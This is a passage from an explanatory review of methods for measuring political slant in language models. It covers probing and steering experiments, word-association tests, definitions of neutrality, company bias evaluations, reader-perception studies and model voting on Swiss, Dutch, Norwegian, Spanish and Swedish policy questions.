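Here *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i* and *zᵢ* is how active it is. The table shows the averages over the 84 prompts.

| Part of the score | Average | Share of 0.169 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.114 | 68% |
| Active features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Error | 0.013 | 8% |

On a typical prompt, about 34 features raised the score by a total of 0.232 and about 30 lowered it by 0.191. One feature accounted for nearly 80% of the small net increase. The tweets that activated it most covered subjects as different as Chinese military spending and civil rights, but they shared numbered points, cited sources and formal, investigative language. Republicans wrote eighteen of them and Democrats two. The instruction-tuned model also writes formal, organised answers, so its style pushes its score towards the Republican side.

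Tam also read the tweets that most activated other features and found five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on President Biden or support for progressive laws. In the instruction-tuned model, all five were inactive on every prompt.

Tam attributes the constant to the congressional tweets the autoencoder learned from, so it should reflect where those tweets fall on the partisan direction. The published numbers don't fit this explanation. Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 and Republican ones 0.080, so the average of all the tweets must lie between those values, below the constant of 0.114. An autoencoder's constant doesn't have to equal the average of its training data, because the features can add to it or subtract from it.

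If the tweets and prompts use the same scale, every tweet's score also includes the constant. The constant then accounts for most of the distance between 0.169 and zero, but none of the 0.089 gap between 0.169 and the Republican tweets' 0.080. That gap has to come from the features and the error. The formal-register feature adds only about 0.03 to a prompt's score, so register leaves most of the gap unexplained. The inactive policy features are better evidence that the offset isn't a Republican position on policy.

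The comparison also depends on Tam's finding that the answers were balanced, but Tam describes no raters or scoring rules for this judgement. For instance, the model's answer about diversity programmes in the federal government explained what they "are designed to promote", which a critic of the programmes might not accept as neutral. Raters from both parties who didn't know the study's purpose would provide a stronger test.

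The comparison with the base model is also weaker than it looks, because Tam trained the probe on the instruction-tuned version and applied it to both. Tam warns that the base model's scores therefore have no definite partisan meaning. Instruction tuning did narrow the range along this one direction, but a probe trained on the base model might find a different one. All the results come from one fairly small model. Tam notes that other training methods could produce a different pattern, especially in a model such as Grok, whose developer gave it a distinctive editorial voice.

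### Changing the activations

A probe can find information that the model never uses when generating text. To test whether the partisan information affects the output, Tam used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations during generation. Steering the base model along the anti-Biden feature made it call federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the instruction-tuned model, steered the same way, still described the programmes' aims. Tam concludes that instruction tuning cuts the causal link between partisan features and the text.

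That conclusion is too strong for the partisan direction as a whole. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam steered the same instruction-tuned model along the full probe direction on 150 prompts, and its text changed. When steered left, the model completed "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" with benefits for 41 million workers. When steered right, it gave a cost of about $1,200 a year for the average family. Responses to some prompts without political content also changed. For the best places to move to, the model suggested cities such as Austin and Portland when steered one way and Oklahoma City and Tulsa when steered the other. Its advice on which car to buy showed no such shift.

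The strength of the steering may explain why the two experiments had different results. In *The Neutral Mask*, at the strongest setting, the full direction moved the partisan score by 12 points, while each of the two policy features that Tam tested moved it by less than 1.5. Instruction tuning may have left the link intact but made the model harder to steer.

Steering didn't always work as expected. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam steered it. Removing the partisan direction should have made the text neutral if all the slant lay along it. This produced a plain biographical sentence about Bernie Sanders, but the model still completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests that some of the slant lies in other directions or reappears in later layers.

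These experiments show that the direction can influence what the model writes when someone changes the activations by 15–30% of their size. Ordinary conversations may never cause such a change. To link internal scores to everyday slant, an auditor would need to show that prompts with higher scores get more Republican answers. Tam saw this pattern across the 84 prompts in the base model's completions, but not in the instruction-tuned model's answers.

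### Predicting ideology from a name

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a political direction in three other small models: Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. They used politicians' voting records as labels instead of the party behind a tweet. They asked the model to generate a statement by each of 552 politicians, nearly all of whom served in the 2019–2021 Congress. They then recorded the activations of the model's attention heads (1,024 in Llama 2), the components that bring in information from other words.

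The researchers trained a linear probe on each head to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard measure of ideology that runs from −1 for the most liberal voting record to 1 for the most conservative. For politicians left out of the training, the rankings from the best head in each model had a correlation of about 0.85 with the rankings by actual score. Averaging the 32 best heads raised the correlation to between 0.86 and 0.89. More flexible, non-linear probes did about as well. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15.

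The gap between the parties raises these figures, as it does for Rheault and Cochrane's party positions. If two parties of equal size had no overlap in ideology, a probe that separated them but ordered the members of each at random would still get a rank correlation of 0.75.

The prompts contained little more than a name, so the models may have memorised facts about famous politicians. Kim and his colleagues therefore applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts naming 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with Ad Fontes Media's ratings of the outlets, which are made by analysts working in politically balanced groups. This supports the idea that the probes found a general liberal–conservative direction, though the models' training text probably also describes the politics of well-known outlets.

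A model can represent Fox News as conservative without being conservative itself. When Mistral generated an essay on immigration, the probe's output moved to the liberal side during the supporters' arguments and to the conservative side during the opponents'. The probe was tracking whose view the text described. A balanced essay could therefore have an average score well away from zero if one side's arguments took up more words.

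To steer the models, Kim and colleagues changed each selected head's activations *x* to

*x*′ = *x* + *ασθ*

where *θ* is the probe's direction, *σ* is the usual spread of the activations, and *α* sets the strength and side of the push. They generated 1,134 short essays on nine issues and had GPT-4o rate their slant, after checking that its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people from across the political spectrum. The correlation between *α* and the rated slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, and less reliably on free speech and trust in science.

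Without steering, all three models' essays leaned liberal on average, whereas Tam judged Llama 3.1's answers balanced. The prompts may account for much of this difference. Kim and his colleagues started each answer with "I believe that", which commits the model to an opinion, while Tam used unfinished sentences that the model could complete with a list of views.

The internal score and the text also disagree for Mistral. The probe's outputs across many policy essays hinted at a conservative skew, while the separate set of unsteered essays leaned liberal. In both studies, an auditor who took the sign of the internal score as the model's politics would have been wrong.

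In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues warn that a single direction can mix different political concepts, and they probe several dimensions instead. For example, a probe trained on American parties may combine views on taxes with views on abortion, because American politicians who agree on one usually agree on the other.

### Asking the model to pair words

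When the internal vectors are private, an auditor can test associations with a prompt. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed one such test in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. The model receives two names, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and a shuffled list of words about weddings and offices, and has to write one of the names after each word.

The score adds the share of each kind of word that went to the expected name and subtracts 1. For an invented political version, suppose the list has ten positive and ten negative words, and the model has to choose between "Democrats" and "Republicans". If it gives eight of the positive words to Democrats and seven of the negative words to Republicans, the score is

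0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5

A score of 1 means the model assigned every positive word to Democrats and every negative word to Republicans, and −1 means the reverse. Random choices score 0 on average, and assigning every word to the same party also scores 0.

Auditors need to check which version of the score a study uses, because the same answer can show a slight association under one version and a strong one under the other. The calculation above follows the paper's worked examples, which divide by the total number of positive or negative words. The paper's formula divides instead by the number of words each name received. The two versions give 0.50 and 0.51 in the example above, but they can differ much more. If a model gives Democrats all ten positive words and nine of the ten negative words, leaving one negative word for Republicans, the first version gives 1 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.1 and the second gives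 10/19 + 1 − 1, or about 0.53.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, but not on political parties. They found the expected associations for most of them. In one run, GPT-4 gave all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black". But when the researchers asked it ambiguous questions from a standard bias test, 98% of the time it correctly answered that there wasn't enough information. A political audit could similarly find slanted word pairings in a model that writes balanced essays.

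The pairing test also forces the model to choose, so the model cannot answer that a word fits both parties or neither. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, a study from August 2026, tested eight models on guessing people's social status from their surnames. When the test allowed the models to decline, four did so every time, although they had given estimates when the test required an answer.

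Scores based on GPT-4's pairings agree only partly with scores based on embedding vectors. GPT-4's internal vectors are private, so Bai and her colleagues used two of OpenAI's separate embedding models as substitutes. The two kinds of score correlated at 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 after averaging by stereotype. Some of the disagreement may be because the vectors and the pairings came from different models.

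### From pairings to decisions

Bai and her colleagues also tested whether the pairings predicted GPT-4's decisions. In one task, the model described a couple called Julia and Ben, then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. Across the stereotypes, a one-point rise in the pairing score, the distance from no association to the strongest possible one, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. That would raise a probability of 50% to 73%.

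However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word pairings were already in the context when it generated the decision. A model that has just written "wedding – Julia" may assign the workshops to match. The decisions also closely resembled the pairings. The study shows that biased pairings and biased decisions can occur together, but it may overstate how well a pairing test predicts behaviour in an unrelated conversation.

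*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured associations and decisions separately in eight models, using Chilean surnames that suggest different social classes. In the association test, each model divided 100 points among possible levels of university or school. Elite surnames got significantly more high-status points than common ones in seven of the eight models, by margins of 7 to 62 points. They scored higher than a control group of rare surnames with no elite connotation in all eight.

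The same models then assessed applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The applicants' records stayed identical while the surnames changed. In five models, any advantage for elite surnames was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three showed no consistent advantage. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest gap in association and almost no gap in its decisions. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effects was 0.20, far from statistically significant. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but a finer comparison of 80 combinations of models and surname pairs gave a correlation of only 0.07.

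The two studies may be compatible. Abdullah X's applicants had detailed records, so a model could assess them without using the surname. Bai and her colleagues tested decisions in which the model had little relevant evidence besides a person's group. Similarly, a partisan association might have little effect when a chatbot summarises a bill the user has supplied, and more when someone asks which of two unknown candidates is more likely to be honest. An auditor should test both situations before using word pairings to predict political slant.

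### Comparing models with people

Bai and her colleagues caution against comparing their scores with human results on the Implicit Association Test, because people's scores come from reaction times and a model's from written choices. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) avoids this problem by using data in which people and models did the same task. The task was to give the first three words that came to mind for each of about 12,000 cue words. The data contain 100 rounds of answers from people and from each of the models Mistral, Llama 3 and Haiku.

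The researchers turned each set of answers into a network, with stronger links between words that people or models connected more often. To compare the parties, they activated "democrat" or "republican" and let the activation spread. At each step, a word keeps half its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to link strength. If "republican" starts with 100 units and its only links are to "elephant" and "senator", with strengths of 3 and 2, it keeps 50 units and passes on 30 and 20. After many steps, the activation of words linked to different emotions indicates how the emotional associations of the two party names differ.

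Across tests of gender, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and party, the researchers found both similarities and differences between models and people. On the party test, the human network combines everyone's answers, so it could look moderate even if Democrats and Republicans have opposite associations with each party. Separate networks for each party's supporters would give an auditor a more useful comparison. The party test also relies on one pair of words, and "republican" can also mean a supporter of a republic.

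The networks also differ in structure. A word in the human network has an average of 26 links, compared with 8 in Haiku's, so activation can spread along more paths. A difference in emotional associations could therefore partly reflect how varied the answers were.

### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, which can change the results of a pairing test. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran Bai and her colleagues' test on 15 social stereotypes, 50 times each, with and without reasoning. The table gives the average scores.

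| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The score fell by more than two thirds for GPT and Claude and barely changed for Gemini and Llama. The Claude result is easier to interpret than the GPT result because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in one model. For GPT they compared two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which also differ in other ways. For Llama they could only add an instruction to think step by step.

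Reasoning might weaken all the associations a model has learned from text, or only those that developers train it to avoid. To find out which, Apsel and Jones tested words that are neutral in themselves but tend to appear near positive or negative words. "Restore", for example, often occurs near "peace" and "health", and "cause" near "damage" and "illness". Reasoning didn't significantly reduce these associations in any model. They suggest that reasoning may bring out the values developers emphasised in training, which concern race and gender but not neutral words like these.

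These results don't show whether party names would behave like "restore" or like the social groups. Some developers train models to be politically even-handed, but a model that avoids calling Republicans dishonest in an essay may still pair "Republican" with "dishonest" in a list. An auditor should run the test at each reasoning setting that users can choose and report the scores separately.

### What "implicit" means for a model

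Researchers who use pairing tests often describe the result as implicit bias, a term from psychology whose meaning is disputed. As Apsel and Jones explain, psychologists traditionally took the Implicit Association Test to reveal unconscious attitudes that people were unwilling or unable to express. An increasingly popular alternative is that the test measures associations people absorb from their surroundings, whatever they believe. Someone who often hears a group's name together with crime may link the two quickly while rejecting the stereotype. People's scores on the test correlate only weakly with the attitudes they report.

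The newer interpretation is easier to apply to a language model, which learns from patterns of words in text. If news stories often mention Republicans and tax cuts together, a model can learn the link without favoring or opposing either. But the experiment with reasoning shows that the pairing score can fall sharply when the same model reasons first, so the score doesn't directly measure what the model learned from text.

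Bai and her colleagues use "implicit" to mean measured indirectly, and say the term implies nothing about conscious or unconscious states. A political pairing test is therefore not evidence that a chatbot has a hidden party loyalty. An auditor can avoid suggesting otherwise by reporting the result literally, for example that a model assigned eight of ten positive words to Democrats when it had to choose between the parties.

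## Choosing the political scale and its neutral point

The political position at the midpoint of an association score or a classifier's probability depends on the text and labels used to build the measure. A word scores zero on a political axis when it is equally close to both sets of seed words in a particular body of text. A classifier's dividing line depends on its training examples. Suppose researchers could place political language on a scale from 0 to 10, and their Democratic and Republican training texts averaged 2 and 8. The line would fall at about 5. If they used speeches by more moderate Republicans, averaging 6, the line would fall at about 4, and a text at 4.5 would be classified as Republican instead of Democratic. The share of texts from each party also matters. If 70% of the training texts are Republican, a typical classifier gives a text with no party signal a 70% chance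 of being Republican.

Language models that rate slant also differ in where they put the centre. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, whereas the closed models in *Left, Right, or Center?* labelled too many articles as centrist.

Rozado and al-Gharbi could not determine where unbiased news would fall on their scale. Llama's balanced answers scored as Republican on Tam's probe partly because of their register. An auditor needs a reference point from outside the measure to call a chatbot neutral, rather than just further left or right than another.

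### One answer, five reference points

Suppose someone in an invented country asks a chatbot whether to tax sugary drinks. It answers, "Supporters say the tax would cut tooth decay and pay for school meals. Opponents say it would raise poor families' food bills and wouldn't change what people drink." Whether this answer is neutral depends on the reference point.

| Reference point | Fact about the invented country | Verdict on the answer |
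|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | The chatbot answers the same way when someone asks whether to leave the drinks untaxed | Neutral |
| Midpoint between the parties | Both main parties back the tax and disagree only about the rate | Slanted against the tax |
| Public opinion | 70% of voters back the tax | Slanted against the tax |
| Readers' perceptions | 75% of supporters approve of the answer but only 50% of opponents, who miss any mention of shops near the border | Slanted towards the tax |
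| Accuracy | People drank much less sugar in every country that tried the tax | Slanted against the tax |

If the neutral point is the midpoint between parties, other researchers can check it because party positions are public. But the midpoint moves when the parties do. When Labour moved towards the centre under Tony Blair, the midpoint between Labour and the Conservatives moved right, so a text that stayed the same would have seemed to move left. The midpoint also doesn't account for views that no party holds.

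Polls can include those views. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, a tool that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built to compare models' leanings with opinion polls. Such comparisons can reveal whose views a model leaves out. But a popular view isn't necessarily neutral. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies of this kind don't argue that the distribution of public opinion is neutral, or that the zero point of a political quiz is. It is also unclear what matching the public would mean, since a chatbot could give the majority's answer every time or give each answer as often as the public does. On a question that splits voters 51 to 49, a chatbot that took the first approach would never express the view of nearly half of them.

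Mirrored requests let an auditor test a chatbot for slant without knowing where the political centre is. The auditor asks for one essay in favour of a tax and one against it, then compares their quality. The requests must differ only in the side they take, though, and a chatbot that wrote two equally bad essays could pass.

Readers' perceptions are closer to what most people worry about, the effect of slanted answers on the public. Their weakness is that partisans tend to see even careful coverage of a controversial topic as biased (the hostile media effect). Both sides could also approve of an answer that repeats a false belief they share.

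Requiring accuracy would rule out that answer, but Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that accuracy isn't enough. A writer can mislead people using only true statements, for example by leaving out important facts or choosing unrepresentative examples. Facts also can't settle how to weigh children's teeth against poor families' food bills.

Stray also rejects the idea that a neutral AI should have no effect on anyone's opinions. Developers could train a model to leave people's voting intentions unchanged, but this would reward the model for hiding good arguments from anyone who might find them persuasive.

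An auditor who treats both sides equally still has to decide which questions have two sides. Stray gives the example of the shape of the Earth. It would be tiresome for a chatbot to present the case for a flat Earth every time, but someone has to distinguish that question from a real controversy. The definitions that AI companies use leave this decision open.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure bias

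OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five kinds of biased behaviour:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of a question on which there are several legitimate views
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 for no bias to 1 for extreme bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias, while charged questions produced more, especially those with liberal wording.

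These scores measure the amount of bias but not its direction, so two models with opposite slants could both score 0.1. A score of zero is also out of reach in practice, since even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its own standard of objectivity scored above zero. OpenAI then used those answers to refine the grader's instructions, so the test is a good way to check whether a model follows OpenAI's definition, but it is not independent evidence that the definition is right.

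OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so this figure doesn't measure how often political answers are biased. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics, covering tasks such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick.

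Anthropic tested its own models with their public system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes guidance on political even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It acknowledges that such differences may affect the results. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude may therefore partly reflect the instructions, and Gemini's score is more impressive than it looks because Gemini had no such guidance.

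The choice of grader seems to have mattered less for most models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgements about even-handedness, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed on 85%. The two AI graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

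The even-handedness score can also conflict with accuracy. One of Anthropic's task types is a question about what research supports a position. If the research strongly favours one side, a model that reports it accurately will produce stronger evidence for that side, and a grader looking for equally strong evidence may mark it down. Anthropic wants Claude to present multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate views exist. Someone therefore has to decide which questions meet these conditions.

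Anthropic has continued to use the test. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 all scored within about one percentage point of one another. Sonnet 5 mentioned opposing perspectives nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. Because the even-handedness scores are so close together and so near the maximum, the rate at which models mention opposing perspectives is now more useful for telling them apart.

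### What readers perceive

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall gave 30 political questions to 24 models, then showed Americans pairs of anonymous answers and asked them to judge the slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as significantly biased towards Democratic views. Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Stanford GSB reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

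The hostile media effect could explain why Republicans saw a Democratic slant, but not why Democrats saw one too. This agreement between the parties is the strongest part of the evidence, though it doesn't show that the answers were inaccurate or left anything out. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans.

Stray and his colleagues use readers in another way. They argue that neutrality exists to keep both sides' trust, so they define the neutral answer by approval. An answer qualifies only if no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The answers that meet this condition form what economists call the Pareto frontier, *P*. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂:

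*y*\* = the *y* in *P* that minimises |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|

Here are invented approval scores for three answers about the drinks tax:

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| The original answer | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| The same answer with a sentence about border shops | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| A refusal to discuss the tax | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The refusal has no gap, but both sides prefer each of the other two answers, so it isn't on the frontier. Of those two, the one that mentions border shops has the smaller gap, so it is the neutral answer. The calculation finds only the best of the answers that people have rated, so an auditor who tested only poor answers would get a poor definition of neutral.

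To test the idea, the researchers took 200 questions about 20 controversial American issues, such as abortion and gun control, from Reddit posts. They collected eight answers to each question, and 7,434 Americans rated four answers each. Answers that gave each side one short paragraph reached the neutral point most often. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% and was less than 10% below their approval of answers that argued for their own side.

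The models' ordinary answers did less well. On average, the liberal side approved more of the answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, while Grok's answers showed no such lean overall, though they varied by issue. This agrees with the perceived slant in the earlier study, although approving of an answer isn't the same as finding it unslanted. All 20 issues were chiefly about values. For example, the researchers asked about support for carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing, so the results can't show how approval would work when one side has its facts wrong.

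### When two tests disagree about one model

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* published its own test of chatbots. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.8 gave exclusively left-leaning answers 43% of the time and presented both sides 57% of the time, which adds up to 100% and leaves no exclusively right-leaning answers. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

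Opus 4.8 had done about as well on Anthropic's paired prompts as Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had scored at 96% a few months earlier. This result and the *Post*'s can both be right, because a model can write equally good essays for each side on request and still favour the left when asked a direct question. If some of the *Post*'s questions depended on facts, an accurate answer might also have counted as left-leaning.

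The choice of test has commercial consequences. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors, as Stray and colleagues recount. Hall pointed out in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the demand came without guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias. A supplier whose model gave the invented drinks-tax answer could therefore pass under one standard and fail under another. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its paired-prompt results while the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Companies under this pressure have an incentive to choose a standard that their own models meet.

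### A questionnaire and 48 referendums

All these disagreements concern where to put the neutral point. A single left–right scale also assumes that a model that leans left on one set of questions will lean left on another. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested this assumption in Switzerland by asking models two kinds of political question.

The first was Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views. Barmettler compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of parliament. The models tended to agree most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

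The second was a set of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Nine leading models read the official summary of each proposal and voted yes or no. Barmettler compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations, leaving out Gemini because it refused to vote 98% of the time. Most of the other eight agreed more with the centrist party Die Mitte than with any other party. On average, the models agreed with the Social Democrats more than with Die Mitte by 4 percentage points on Smartvote, but agreed more with Die Mitte by 22 points in the referendums.

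For each model, Barmettler also calculated the correlation between a party's left–right position and the model's agreement with it. A negative correlation means that agreement falls towards the right. The average correlation was −0.77 on Smartvote and 0.34 in the referendums. This increase has a *p*-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with eight models, so the correlation must have risen for every model. However, none of the eight referendum correlations was individually significant, which is unsurprising with only six parties.

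Part of the shift came from models that voted no to almost everything. Grok voted yes in 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral in 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Voting no this often can look like a political position. If a left-wing party recommends yes in 30 of the referendums and a centrist party in 20, a model that always votes no will agree with the left-wing party 18 times and the centrist party 28 times, regardless of what is being proposed. But the other six models voted yes 45% to 65% of the time, so their shift needs another explanation.

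Barmettler suggests that models agree with progressive principles but become more cautious when they see a specific law and its costs. But the contrast between the two tests is less clear, since one Smartvote question asks about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, which is fairly specific. The Smartvote prompts also included arguments for and against each proposal, while the referendum summaries in the main comparison did not. The two tests covered different issues as well, and the models may lean further left on some than on others.

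The models may also have memorized the results. GPT-5.4's answers matched the majority vote in 47 of the 48 referendums. If centrist parties were usually on the winning side, a model that reproduced the results would seem centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the public on referendums held after a model's release, but there were too few of these to rule out a moderate effect.

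The scale can change the result even when the answers stay the same. Barmettler also mapped the Smartvote answers in two dimensions. On that map, the models were closest to Die Mitte and the Green Liberals, although their agreement scores were highest with parties further left. The models were left of the average member of parliament. The Swiss People's Party has about 32% of the weight in that average because it had 58 of the 184 members. If each of the six parties counted equally, its share would fall to about 17%, and the neutral point would move away from the party's position.

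### Two axes from parliamentary votes

Chen and Elderson Nosti replaced the questionnaire with 2,701 real motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from Norway's and 2,480 from Spain's. They gave the models only the part of each motion that proposed an action, without the persuasive introduction, and had them vote for or against it. On the Spanish motions, the models could also abstain.

To turn the votes into positions, the researchers used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists score parties on two axes, one from the economic left to the economic right and one from green and libertarian views to traditional and nationalist ones. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts a party's two scores from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. When they left out one party at a time, the regression recovered 81% to 97% of the variation in the parties' scores.

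In the Netherlands, the models scored in the same range as the progressive and centre-left parties on the economic axis but not on the cultural axis. On the cultural axis, those parties scored about 1 to 2, while the models scored about 5 to 6, near moderate or mildly traditional parties such as the Christian Democrats. Anyone who saw only the economic score would expect the models to share the progressive parties' views on immigration and civil liberties. In Norway the models were close to the progressive parties on both axes, and in Spain they fell between the moderate left and the centre.

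The regression was fit to at most 15 parties per country, all of which vote fairly consistently. A language model that voted almost at random would still get a position, quite possibly a moderate one. Several of the models were small or old, such as Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so some of the apparent moderation could reflect inconsistent voting. Still, the Dutch result is a good reason to report both axes.

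### Issue by issue in Sweden

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) examined single issues before Sweden's 2026 election. It combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces. Each request had three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. Six models produced 148,302 responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the usable ones, though humans had not yet finished checking its labels.

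For the neutral requests, a text that argued only for the proposal scored 2, a balanced text 0, and a text that argued only against it −2. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts entirely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against, and refused three times. Leaving out the refusals, its average was

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 ≈ −0.46

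Half of the texts opposed the proposal and about a sixth supported it, but the average makes this look like mild opposition. Similarly, an average of zero could come from 74 balanced texts or from 37 supporting and 37 opposing. An auditor should publish the full distribution as well as the average.

The researchers also measured the average distance between each model's scores and each party's positions. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant for any model. The distance measure is also flawed because parties could score −2, −1, 1 or 2 on an issue, but never 0. A model that wrote only balanced texts would therefore be at least one point from every party on every issue, and its closest party would be the one with the mildest positions. This matters most for ChatGPT's model, which wrote mainly balanced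 texts on 77 of the 107 issues.

The differences between models were clearer on single issues. Grok was more supportive than the others of deporting dual citizens and of requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants. The other five models averaged 0.83 on the proposal for a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals are politically opposed.

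The wording may explain that contradiction. One "neutral" request asked for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which assumes a side. No model wrote mainly against any proposal in the neutral version, so much of the apparent support may be a tendency to go along with the request. In the Swiss referendums, Grok and Mistral had the opposite tendency. Comparing models that received identical requests only partly solves this problem, because some models may go along with requests more than others. Grok's scores on the two gender proposals are better evidence of a conservative lean, since it supported the third legal gender less than the other models did and supported the repeal more.

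An auditor can separate a model's political lean from its tendency to support whatever the prompt proposes by reversing every proposal. Suppose a model scores 0.8 for support when asked to write about introducing a tax and 0.6 when asked to write about rejecting it. Half the difference, 0.1, is its lean towards the tax, and the average, 0.7, is its tendency to support either proposal.

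## Sampling prompts, askers and repeated answers

A model's slant score can change depending on whether a prompt proposes a tax or its rejection, but also with the question's wording, format, language and any hint about who is asking. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs. A chatbot therefore has a distribution of slant scores, and any single figure is an average over part of it. An auditor has to choose which part to measure, such as neutral requests for essays or questions from conservative users, before deciding how many answers to collect.

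### Questionnaires and forced choices

Early audits mostly used questionnaires written for people. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 statements, such as "the rich are too highly taxed", each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. It converts the answers into two scores from −10 to 10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Ten of the 12 studies used prompts meant to make the models pick one of the four answers.

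Röttger and colleagues removed that instruction and gave the test to ten models from 2023. Four never chose a valid option, and no model did so for more than 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were refusals. Forcing a choice therefore hides the balanced answers that these models often gave without the instruction.

Small changes in wording also changed the scores. The researchers tried ten versions of the opening question on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, replacing "opinion" with "view", for example. One such change moved Mistral's economic score from −3.6 to −6.0. For both models, the largest gap between two wordings was bigger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. Both models stayed on the libertarian left under every wording, so the wording affected how far they leaned more than which way.

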